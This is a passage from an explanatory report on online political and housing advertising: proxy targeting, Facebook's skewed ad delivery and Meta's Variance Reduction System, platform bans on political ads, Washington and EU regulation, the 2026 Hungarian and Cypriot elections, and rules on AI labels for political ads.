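A proxy is a permitted attribute that predicts a forbidden one. For example, a segregated city of 100,000 adults, 30,000 of them Black, might have five postal codes of 20,000 adults each. Two of the postal codes have 12,000 Black adults each, and the other three have 2,000 each. An advertiser who may not select by race can select by postal code instead.

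| Audience | Adults | Black adults | Share who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| The two postal codes | 40,000 | 24,000 | 60% |
| The other three | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10% |

Google's rule for election ads allows advertisers to target by postal code, even where this closely tracks race. If two of a city's five postal codes contain 80% of its Black adults, an advertiser can reach that 80% by choosing those two codes or exclude them by choosing the other three.

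Advertisers can get around the rule even more simply by uploading lists of people. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran separate Facebook campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men by uploading names from North Carolina's voter file, a public record that includes each voter's race and gender. They were studying fairness, but a political campaign can get the same file.

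### Experiments on ad delivery

An ad may reach some groups more than others even when the advertiser targets them equally, because the platform still chooses which eligible people see it. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-authors isolated the effect of this choice in *Discrimination through Optimization*, a 2019 study of job and housing ads on Facebook. They ran ads with different content but the same target audience, so if one ad reached mostly men and another mostly women, the advertiser's targeting could not be the cause.

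Facebook reports the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad but not their race. Researchers studying delivery by race therefore build the audience from voter records so that a viewer's location indicates their probable race. Imana and colleagues credit Ali's team with first showing in this way that ad delivery differed by gender and race when the targeting did not.

Imana's team later measured the size of the effect with its own ads, including one for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women. Each audience list was half Black and half white, but fewer of the Black voters matched a Facebook account, so an even delivery would have been about 42% Black. The actual audience was 60 to 65% Black. In all 18 tests, three for each of six ads, the racial makeup of the audience differed from the researchers' estimate of an even delivery by more than 10 percentage points.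 Gender gaps were much smaller, at under 5 points in 15 of the 18 tests.

Delivery can be skewed without anyone at Facebook intending it. The auction favours people whom the software expects to click, and past clicks differ between groups. Prices can also skew delivery. If shops bid heavily to reach women, an employer with a modest bid will reach mostly men. When a campaign tests two messages against each other, each message may also reach different people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) adds that every setting an advertiser chooses could affect who sees the ad.

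For *Ad Delivery Algorithms: The Hidden Arbiters of Political Messaging* (2021), Ali and colleagues ran political ads on Facebook and compared how it delivered them to people of different political leanings. Facebook tended to show an ad to people whose inferred politics matched the ad's, and charged more to reach those on the other side. The effect was strongest for small budgets.

The simplified auction shows why persuasion costs more. To beat the shoe shop, Ruiz's campaign had to bid more than $1 per click for the retired teacher but more than $5 for the electrician, who was a fifth as likely to click. If sympathetic voters click more often, a campaign pays less to excite its supporters than to win over its opponents, and may end up focusing on supporters without having planned to.

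Some of this skew in delivery is harmless. Television audiences also differ by age and politics, and no American law entitles a voter to see both candidates' ads. But Google said its rule was meant to have more people see each ad, and skewed delivery can prevent that. Ali's experiments were on Facebook, so they don't show how much this happens on Google. Campaigns can also use delivery to reach one group without selecting any trait, by writing an ad that only that group is likely to click. AI makes it easy to write dozens of versions, although some AI developers restrict personalised campaign messages in their usage policies.

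### Housing ads, from promises to a court order

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The government alleged, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, that Facebook gave housing advertisers drop-down menus of traits and a map on which they could draw a red line around an area to exclude the people who lived there.

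In October 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race. Facebook promised to fix the problem, but when ProPublica tested the system again in 2017, it could still buy discriminatory housing ads. The Verge Today recounted that ProPublica and other outlets found the tools could exclude ethnic and religious groups from housing, job and insurance ads. They also found that advertisers could use postal codes to exclude these groups, much as in the invented city above. Facebook's changes included renaming "ethnic affinity" as "multicultural affinity".

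Civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued Facebook. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postal code. According to Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes Changes to Housing, Employment, and Credit Ads*, it also removed options to target by multicultural affinity and anything else that appeared to relate to a protected trait.

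Enforcement relied on Facebook recognising the ads. In May 2020 a Wisconsin care agency advertised for personal care workers, and Facebook's explanation of the ad showed that the agency excluded everyone over 54 and targeted people with "African American multicultural affinity", according to The Verge Today.

Under the settlement, Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences for these advertisers with Special Ad Audiences, which was meant to find similar people without using sensitive traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both tools and found that the demographic bias persisted, as one would expect from the proxy example. If a source list consists mostly of women, software without gender data can still find women through the pages they like and the things they buy.

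The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook, charged it with discrimination, and passed the case to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day in June 2022. The complaint covered ad delivery as well as targeting, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to select who would see a housing ad. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, and paid $115,054, the most the law allowed.

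Other, far more important terms required Meta to withdraw Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, build a system to correct skewed ad delivery, and show an outside reviewer that the system met numerical targets. Cormican (2022) explained in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that Meta also withdrew the tool for job and credit ads.

None of these limits applied to political ads. Advertisers use the same form to declare housing ads and political ads, but Meta tells developers that the political label does not affect targeting.

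| Ads | Traits an advertiser may choose | Uploaded lists | Similar people | Correction of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election ads on Google, from January 2020 | Age, gender, postal code | No | No | None announced |
| Political ads on Facebook in the US, from March 2022 | Age, gender, postal code, interests that Meta does not class as sensitive | Yes | Yes | None |
| Housing ads on Facebook in the US, from January 2023 | Broad location, interests unrelated to protected traits | Yes | No | Yes |

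### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ad impressions (times an ad appears on someone's screen) that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days, then the group's share of impressions for this particular ad. "Variance" here means half the sum of the gaps between these two shares across all groups, which differs from the usual statistical meaning.

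Suppose that a landlord advertises a flat and the figures come out like this:

| Group | Share of the eligible audience's impressions | Share of this ad's impressions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 18% | 3 points |
| White | 55% | 42% | 13 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The gaps add up to 30, so the variance is 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the ad's impressions from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

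Meta corrects the balance by changing the landlord's bids. Suppose the landlord bids $2 per click and a viewer has a 0.4% chance of clicking. The ad is worth 0.8 cents and loses to the shoe shop's ad, which is worth 1 cent. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the landlord's ad is worth 1.2 cents and wins. (Meta's real formula also adds a score for the quality of the ad.) The software repeats the measurement as the ad runs and raises or lowers later bids.

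The software that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance, but does not receive the viewer's race or gender. To measure variance, Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and postal code, so it detects discrimination with the same kind of proxy that lets advertisers discriminate.

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% and the share that had to stay within 5%. The targets were slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer, reported that Meta met all eight targets from May to August 2024.

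| Measure | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to the last decimal place, as expected, because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It had no direct access to Meta's internal data and ran no ads. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent. But Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data, looked for samples that were too small and impressions left out of the count, and calculated that these problems together could not have turned a pass into a failure.

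### Independent tests of the system

Imana and colleagues bought each ad twice, for $20 and 24 hours, and declared one copy as a housing ad so that Meta would apply the VRS. None of the ads was actually for housing, because running an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the VRS brought it below 5%.

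The team could not see Meta's baseline, so it estimated one from the average delivery of the corrected ads. This may make the corrected ads look closer to Meta's baseline than they were. But the estimate can't account for the drop in the Black share of the hair product ad's audience from 60–65% to 43–44%.

On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, so Meta had evened out access partly by reducing it for everyone. When the researchers instead divided the same budget equally among four groups, they generally reached more people in every group than the VRS did, so a platform could probably have built a correction that cost advertisers less.

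The targets also left room for evasion. They counted impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would score as perfectly balanced. They also gave every ad the same weight, however widely it was shown. Imana's team estimated the possible effect from a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which they used because Meta publishes the reach of such ads. If Meta left the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, as the 10% target for race would allow, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. There is no sign that Meta did this, but the reviewer's figures could not have ruled it out.

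A smaller test was the most useful for choosing between voluntary and enforced limits. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, without agreeing to public targets. The researchers ran the hair product ad three times under each label.

| Label on the ad | Legal targets | Share of viewers who were Black |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Yes | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | No | 55–60% |
| None | No correction | 60–65% |

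At the midpoint of each range, the enforced version moved the audience by 19 points and the voluntary versions by about 5. These figures come from one ad and three audiences, so the exact sizes may not hold for others. But the company had the same technology in each case and made much smaller changes where nobody had set a target.

The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. More than six years passed between ProPublica's first report and the agreement on targets. The 2019 settlement was also legally binding, but it failed to remove the bias because it required Facebook to withdraw certain tools without setting targets for the results.

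### The end of the settlement in 2026

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Department of Justice. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still runs the VRS. The reviewer's latest report on the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, dates from October 2024, with an update that December.

The limits on targeting were still in place shortly before the deadline. A copy of Meta's help page that ConductAtlas (2026) saved on 31 May listed age, gender, postal code and lookalike audiences among the options that were limited or unavailable for housing ads. Advertisers would notice at once if those options came back, but people outside Meta would notice the end of the VRS only by buying pairs of ads and comparing who saw them, because Meta never told advertisers how the system changed their bids.

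Federal agencies seem unlikely to look for discriminatory ad targeting. The Justice Department and the housing department refused to share their data on discrimination complaints for the first time since the annual report on the subject began in 1996, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The alliance also says the administration tried several times to cut funding for the local groups that investigate such complaints.

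The EU has restricted the targeting of political ads by law, and a Dutch case has dealt with the delivery of job ads. In Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026, a lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminated by gender in choosing who saw job ads. The dispute grew out of research by the campaign group Global Witness, which had paid Facebook to show real vacancies with gender-neutral pictures and wording.

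## Bans on political ads, by choice and in answer to laws

A platform that doesn't want to verify political advertisers or police their targeting can refuse to sell them ads, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Twitter and TikTok banned political ads worldwide in 2019. Google's and Meta's bans were mostly limited to particular markets, and followed a law on political ads there. These bans removed most openly political ads, but advertisers who hid the political nature of their ads often got through, because a platform has to recognise a political ad before it can refuse it.

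### Twitter and TikTok

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced a worldwide ban on political ads in October 2019, arguing that online advertising "brings significant risks to politics". From November, Twitter refused ads from candidates and parties, and ads calling for a law. It still sold ads about causes such as the environment, but limited how they could be targeted. The ban cost Twitter little, since it had earned less than $3 million from political ads in the 2018 US midterms.

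Twitter's ban on political ads lasted less than four years because it depended on who owned the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many large advertisers left, and in January 2023 the company loosened its rules on cause ads in the United States. That August Twitter, by then called X, began accepting ads from American candidates and parties again. The reversal was partial, since X allows political ads in several countries but not in the EU, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of how platforms handled the European elections.

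TikTok has kept its ban but has struggled to enforce it. In October 2022 the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 ads in English and Spanish to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Some gave false information about voting, such as the wrong election day, and others tried to discredit the vote. TikTok approved about 90% of them. Facebook approved some, while YouTube rejected them all and suspended the account. The sample was small, and the researchers withdrew the ads before anyone saw them, so a later check might have caught a few. Still, TikTok could have refused each ad either for being misleading or for being about an election.

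### Pauses around election day

Facebook and Google chose to ban political ads temporarily in 2020. Facebook took no new political ads in the week before the US election on 3 November, then suspended all political ads from 4 November until 4 March 2021, with an exception for two Senate runoffs in Georgia. Google stopped election ads when the polls closed, resumed them in December, and stopped them again in January after the attack on the Capitol.

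Cybersecurity for Democracy, the team that audited Facebook's enforcement, reported that 1,018 advertisers that had run only political ads before the election ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it, during Facebook's pause. A sitting senator who had earlier run for president also advertised during the pause. The researchers again judged ads by who ran them, so some of the 71,426 may have sold T-shirts, but campaigns had to declare those ads too. Many advertisers obeyed the pause. Others kept running ads and "just stopped declaring them as political", Edelson told Michigan Public.

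Under the verification rules, a campaign that declares an ad as political gives up some time and privacy, but under a ban it can't run the ad at all. Advertisers who had been declaring their ads therefore had a new reason to stop, and the platform had to rely on its detector to find a larger number of undeclared political ads.

Later pauses have been shorter. In 2024, Google stopped US election ads when the polls closed on 5 November and resumed them on 11 November, according to its *Update to Political Content policy (November 2024)* (2024). For the 2026 midterms, Meta accepted no new ads about elections, politics or social issues from 27 October to 3 November. An ad could keep running if at least one person had seen it before the deadline, according to Hutchinson's *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (2026). The advertiser could pause and restart the ad or change its budget, bid and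 end date, but could not change its content or targeting.

The rule favors campaigns that plan ahead. Ruiz's aide could write ten ads in mid-October, show each briefly, pause them all, and restart whichever suited the final week, but could not answer a new attack that appeared on television on 29 October. The rule therefore stops last-minute claims that nobody prepared in advance, including truthful replies, while voters still see plenty of political ads.

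### What counts as an issue ad

Ads from candidates are easy to classify under any ban on political ads. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, reports that Meta's definition also covers ads that the advertiser's country regulates as political, and ads about "social issues", for which Meta keeps separate lists for many countries. The American list includes crime, the economy, education and civil rights, and a great many ordinary products touch on at least one of these.

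Each definition of a political ad favours some advertisers over others. For example, a charity might run an ad asking people to support a carbon tax, an oil company might show off its wind farms, and a shop selling solar panels might add a line about saving the planet. A ban on election ads would allow all three. A ban on ads about climate policy would block the charity's ad, probably block the oil company's, and might block the shop's. A ban on ads that press for legislation, which is close to Twitter's old rule, would block the charity's ad but still let the oil company promote its image.

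Mistakes also do more damage under a ban than under a verification rule, because a wrongly flagged advertiser can't prove its identity, add a sponsor's name and try again. Le Pochat warned that by wrongly flagging health ads, Facebook could stop a community group from publicising a vaccination drive. When Meta stopped political and social issue ads in the EU, newsrooms across Europe found that it had taken down some of their ads, according to CJR's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025).

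### Exits from Washington State and Canada

Washington State has required sellers of political ads to open their records to the public since the 1970s. In 2018 its regulator clarified that anyone could ask a platform who had paid for an ad, how and when they had paid, the exact cost, how many times the ad had appeared, and which groups it had targeted and reached.

Google stopped accepting Washington state's political ads that year, and Facebook followed on 28 December. Both still sold some after their bans. Google paid more than $400,000 in 2021 to settle a lawsuit over those sales. The state alleged that Meta had sold hundreds of ads to at least 171 political committees, according to MediaPost's *Washington Court Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Political Ads*. Meta replied that unauthorised ads "sometimes slip through" its screening.

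Three members of the public, one of them the journalist Eli Sanders, asked Meta for records and got incomplete answers. The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) settled the state's case on 18 June 2026. Six of the nine justices found Meta liable. They split over how to count the violations, which left the lower court's penalty standing. That court had found 411 ads with incomplete records and counted each twice, because more than one person had asked about it:

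- 411 × 2 = 822 violations
- 822 × $10,000 = $8.22 million
- $8.22 million × 3, because Meta broke the law intentionally = $24.66 million

Legal costs brought the total to $35.2 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission described the penalty as probably the largest for a campaign finance violation in US history in *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026). Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, so it took in $35.2 million in less than two hours on average.

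The justices disagreed about why Meta had left. Meta called it "financially irrational" to carry political ads under this law, and argued that its exit hurt poorly funded candidates who relied on cheap ads. Three justices thought the argument warranted a trial on how heavy the burden was. They noted that a candidate who wants to win will put up with disclosure rules, while a platform can fill the same space with commercial ads. A federal appeals court had used that reasoning in 2019 to strike down a Maryland law as it applied to newspapers.

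The evidence in the Washington case mostly favours the state. Meta admitted that it already collected all the required information, and its public archive showed much of it. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the archive would cost about $200,000. Meta's expert replied that finding every political ad would require continuing human review. That is a fair point given the audits, but the expert gave no cost estimate after two years of evidence-gathering. At the hearing, Meta conceded that it could comply. The trial judge had concluded that the company didn't want the public to "see how the sausage is made".

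In December 2018, Canada passed a narrower law that required large platforms to keep a public registry of political ads during campaigns and to add each new ad within about a day. Google said its auction system couldn't do this in time and refused political ads for the 2019 federal election. Facebook, which ran a similar auction, built the registry and kept selling political ads, so at least one such company could comply. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) records a similar partial withdrawal in France, where Twitter stopped campaign and issue ads in response to national rules, and Google refused ads on any "debate of general interest" in April and May 2019.

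### What the EU's regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) is much broader than either law. It covers any paid message from a politician or party, unless it is purely private or commercial, and any other message that is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or the making of a law. To apply the second test, a company has to weigh the message's content, sponsor, language, timing, audience and purpose.

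Each political ad needs a label that names the sponsor, whoever controls the sponsor, and the election or law the ad concerns. A linked notice must state what the ad cost, whether the money came from inside the EU, and, where feasible, how many people saw the ad. Large platforms must keep all this information public for seven years. In the three months before an election, only EU citizens, foreign residents with the right to vote, and organisations free of foreign control may buy ads about it.

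The limits on targeting go well beyond anything Google or Meta had adopted. A platform may use personal data to choose who sees a political ad only if

- it collected the data from that person directly,
- the person explicitly agreed to this use for political ads, separately from any other consent, and
- it does no profiling with sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity, health or political opinions.

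The same conditions apply to ad delivery. If only one user in ten agreed, a campaign could not use personal data to reach the other nine. The platform must offer users who don't agree an equivalent service without political ads. It also may not use the data of anyone it knows is more than a year below voting age. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The regulation does not require anyone to sell political ads. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and completed it on 22 September 2025. Meta stopped selling them on 6 October, four days before the rules took full effect.

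### Unworkable law or unwelcome scrutiny

Google explained its EU ban on political ads in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024). It said that the regulation's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to so many ads, that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries, and that key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. The European Commission in fact published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) focused on targeting. The company said it would have had to offer a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, with no guarantee that regulators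 would accept it.

Critics saw Google's and Meta's withdrawal as a choice to avoid scrutiny. Loucas Fourlas, a Cypriot member of the European Parliament who supported the regulation's aims, called Meta's reaction "extreme" in Politis' *Meta to Halt Paid Political Advertising Across the EU Starting October 6*. The critics' best evidence is that leaving did not solve the problem Google complained about most, identifying political ads, because a company has to identify them whether it bans or labels them. Selling them would probably have made identification easier, since the regulation makes sponsors declare their own ads and holds them responsible for the declaration. The platform has to demand a correction when a declaration is plainly wrong. Leaving did free both companies from publishing the information required in the notices and from asking users for consent.

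The two readings fit different laws. Washington asked for records that Meta already had, and the compliance cost Meta disputed was small, so reluctance to disclose explains that exit better. The EU's consent rule would have changed the product itself, and a commercial motive seems enough to explain the withdrawal there. Advertisers in Hungary, an unusually large market for political ads, spent about €10.6 million on them on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. Sums of that size are hardly worth risking a fine of 6% of turnover, even if a company could comply with some effort. Calling the law "unworkable" is therefore an exaggeration, but lawmakers share the blame. They wrote a demanding law for a business its biggest sellers could easily give up, and issued the guidance at the last moment. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors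 online campaigning, explores changes to lower the cost of compliance.

### European elections under the bans

Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026 was the first big test of the bans. Before they took effect, the governing party Fidesz and its allies had paid for 87% of the country's political ads on Google and Meta. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) found that most of these ads had disappeared by December 2025. Parties and politicians that had spent heavily were running either no ads or ads with much less political content.

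Most of the remaining ads came from groups close to the government. One of them, the National Resistance Movement, launched 76 ads between 10 October and 4 December to promote eight AI-made videos, including one of the opposition leader Péter Magyar raving in a straitjacket. Another was a cartoon in which a fox warns animals living by the river Tisza about a property tax. Tisza is also the name of Magyar's party, a reference that any Hungarian adult would have understood but that Meta's filter did not detect. Meta eventually removed 47 of the 76 ads. Ten of those had run for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. It removed only 21 of 30 versions of one video, although all 30 were identical except for their target audience. The most popular video got 28 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people, while a similar video that the group did not advertise got 28,000.

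Google's filter misfiled political ads under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles" and "Beauty and Personal Care", and sometimes gave identical ads different headings.

The problem continued into the campaign. In January, 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 ads on Facebook, and Meta removed 19 as political, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the Berlin civil liberties group Liberties, counted 183 ads from the National Resistance Movement by late March. Meta had classed 84% of them as political, often after they had reached large audiences, but the movement could keep buying more. A new profile with a Russian businessman's photograph bought at least 34 ads in the last two weeks, which 6.8 million users saw before Meta removed many of them. Hungary had no working authority to enforce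 the EU regulation during the campaign, so nobody in the country could effectively punish sponsors who lied about their ads.

Liberties concluded that the bans had not reduced attempts to influence voters online. That may be true of attempts overall, which moved to fake accounts and paid influencers, but paid advertising almost certainly fell. The National Resistance Movement spent at least 73 million forints in under six months, about 2% of what the government side had spent in the nine months before the bans. The true total was higher, since other groups advertised too and Meta discloses spending only for the ads it catches. The fall was also uneven, because a party that obeyed the ban gave up its ads while its opponent kept some. Researchers found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms in January and February and linked 456 of them to Fidesz, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy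 Observatory (2026).

Cyprus voted on 24 May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that researchers in Cyprus searched the platforms' ad archives for the names and parties of the 753 candidates on the official list.

| Platform | Political ads found | What the platform removed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Less than 1% while they were running; 687 takedown notices within 30 hours of meeting the researchers |
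| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers | One ad in about seven months; 631 within five days of meeting the researchers |
| Google | 15, from one advertiser | Not reported |

Many of the ads on Meta came from candidates' official accounts. One candidate was still advertising after 19 violations. The project took two people about a month each, which is strong evidence that Meta and TikTok could have caught these ads with little effort by checking advertisers against a public list. Disguised sponsors are harder to catch. MEDDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* described five anonymous operations with more than 450 ads in total.

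Google did much better than Meta, apparently because it checks the identity behind an account, while Meta mostly judges each ad by its content. This comparison is uncertain because Google removes ads that break its ban from its public archive, so outsiders can't count them. Researchers could not get the data they needed from X.

A voluntary ban can also gain some legal force. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their own terms, and the Commission has opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to enforce its ban on political ads. Romania had cancelled a presidential election partly because of suspicions about paid campaigns on TikTok.

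### What happened when voters saw no political ads

The European monitors counted ads and views but could not tell whether the ads changed any votes. The best evidence on that comes from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on the 2020 US election. The academics worked with Meta, which could not block publication.

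The study randomly assigned 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users to groups. For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all the political ads it could identify in some participants' feeds with other ads. For a second group on Facebook, it removed only political ads targeted using uploaded lists, visits to the advertiser's website or lookalike audiences. A control group's ads stayed the same, with an average of 23 political ads a week on Facebook. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned ads. They answered surveys before and after, and the researchers also used official records of turnout and donations.

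Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout, donations or support for Donald Trump. For knowledge and polarisation, the results rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. By comparison, graduates in the control group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than non-graduates. Removing only the ads targeted with uploaded lists made no reliable difference either, which weakens one argument for restricting those lists.

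The content of the ads helps explain this. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw ads from their own party. Of the presidential ads, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade.

The ads may still have been worth buying. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 30 extra votes per $1,000 of advertising, while an earlier study estimated that television ads gain about six votes for the same amount. Facebook ads could therefore win a campaign more votes per dollar than television ads without the experiment detecting it. A ban also removes both parties' ads, whose effects partly offset each other in the national result.

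For a race like that one, a ban in the last six weeks would probably have little effect, good or bad. This weakens both Dorsey's fears about online ads and Meta's claim that voters lose important information without them. Other races may differ, because almost everyone in 2020 already had a view of Trump, while most voters in a House district may never have heard of Ruiz. A study of local elections in Mexico estimated, with a very wide margin of error, 23 votes per 1,000 ad views, compared with fewer than one in the American experiment. An experiment on individual users also could not show how campaigns would spend their money if every voter stopped seeing their ads at once.

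The experiment also provides little evidence about ads that give the wrong polling day, or anonymous campaigns that invent a poll on the eve of a vote. These are better reasons for a ban than ordinary campaign ads, but the people behind them are also the least likely to declare that their ads are political.

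## Labels for political ads made with AI

In late 2023, Google and Meta announced that campaigns could run political ads made with AI but had to disclose any realistic image, video or voice of something that never happened. Viewers then see a notice, called an AI label. A few states already had laws on the subject, and more than 30 had them by the 2026 midterms. Yet most of the AI-made ads that researchers identified during that campaign had no label.

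### What Google and Meta require

Google announced its rule on 6 September 2023 and began applying it in mid-November. Meta announced a similar one on 8 November and applied it from January 2024.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | Election ads from verified advertisers | Ads about elections, politics and social issues |
| What the advertiser must disclose | Synthetic or altered content that shows real or realistic-looking people or events in a false way | Realistic images, video or audio of a real person saying or doing something they didn't, of an invented person or event, or of a real event with the footage altered |
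| What is exempt | Edits that don't affect the ad's claims, such as cropping, colour correction and red-eye removal | Edits that don't affect the ad's claims, such as cropping, colour correction and sharpening |
| Who declares it | The advertiser, with a tick box since July 2024 | The advertiser, when creating the ad |
| What the viewer sees | A label from Google on some formats, and the advertiser's own notice on the rest | A notice that Meta adds to the ad and to its ad archive |
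| Penalty | A warning at least seven days before Google suspends the account | Rejection of the ad, with further penalties for repeated failures |

If Ruiz's aide uses AI to brighten a photograph of the candidate at a school, neither company requires a label, because the edit doesn't affect the ad's message. Both companies require one for an AI-made video of Ruiz's opponent promising, in a cloned voice, to close the school. A drawing of the opponent as a cartoon wolf needs no label, since nobody would mistake it for a recording. AI-made stock footage is harder to classify. The wording of both rules seems to cover a realistic scene of a worried couple at a kitchen table if the couple doesn't exist, although few viewers would feel deceived.

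The rules require disclosure but do not forbid deception. Once the aide ticks the disclosure box, the ad with the invented promise can run unless it breaks another of the company's rules.

As with advertiser verification, the platform relies mainly on what the advertiser declares. If the advertiser doesn't declare that an ad was made with AI, the platform has to detect it, which is even harder than detecting an undeclared political ad. A reviewer who follows politics can usually recognise a candidate's ad but may not be able to tell a good synthetic video from a recording.

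Provenance signals, the watermarks or metadata that record how a file was made, could help platforms identify ads that need an AI label. In June 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted an image that appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, as a woman. PolitiFact reported that a check with Google's Gemini model indicated that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. A platform could run a similar check on every political ad, but the check would miss files from tools that add no signal, including many open-weight models, whose users can switch the watermark off.

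Abbott's image was a post, so the rules for ads would not have applied unless someone paid to promote it. Meta and YouTube have separate labelling rules for ordinary posts.

### How long the rules took

The table counts the lag in calendar months from August 2022, when the public could first download the image generator Stable Diffusion. That date is a reasonable estimate of when the tools became widely available.

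| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Washington State and Minnesota pass laws on deepfakes in elections | 9 |
| November 2023 | Google's rule takes effect | 15 |
| January 2024 | Meta's rule takes effect | 17 |
| February 2024 | The Federal Communications Commission rules on AI voices in robocalls | 18 |
| September 2024 | The FEC decides not to write a new rule | 25 |
| October 2024 | A federal judge blocks most of a California law | 26 |
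| June 2026 | More than 30 states have a law that applies to AI in political ads | 46 |
| December 2026 | No federal rule requires AI labels on political ads | 52 |

A deepfake is a realistic fake of a real person. Texas outlawed deceptive deepfake videos in the 30 days before an election in 2019, when few people could make one. The first states acted before the platforms, the reverse of what happened with advertiser verification. But the platforms' rules had much wider coverage than a state law like Minnesota's, because Google and Meta could apply one rule to campaigns across the country.

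The platforms also look faster if their response is measured from the arrival of convincing AI video. Google released Veo 3, which generates video with matching speech, in May 2025. By then Google's labelling rule was 18 months old and Meta's was 16 months old. Both companies had plenty of time to prepare for the AI videos of 2026, so slow rule-making can't explain the missing labels.

Federal regulators moved quickly only when they could apply an existing law. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. That law generally requires callers to get a person's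 consent before making such a call to a mobile phone. The commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. In July 2024 it also proposed requiring television and radio stations to announce when a political ad contained AI-made content, but it never adopted the proposal.

In August 2023 the FEC asked for public comments on a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule, explaining that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applied whatever technology a campaign used. That ban prohibits a campaign from posing as its opponent in a damaging message, and prohibits anyone from raising money by pretending to act for a candidate. If Ruiz's ad named her committee as the sponsor and showed the opponent making an invented promise, the ban would probably not apply, because her campaign would not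 be claiming to speak for the opponent. The commission lost its quorum seven months after declining to write the rule.

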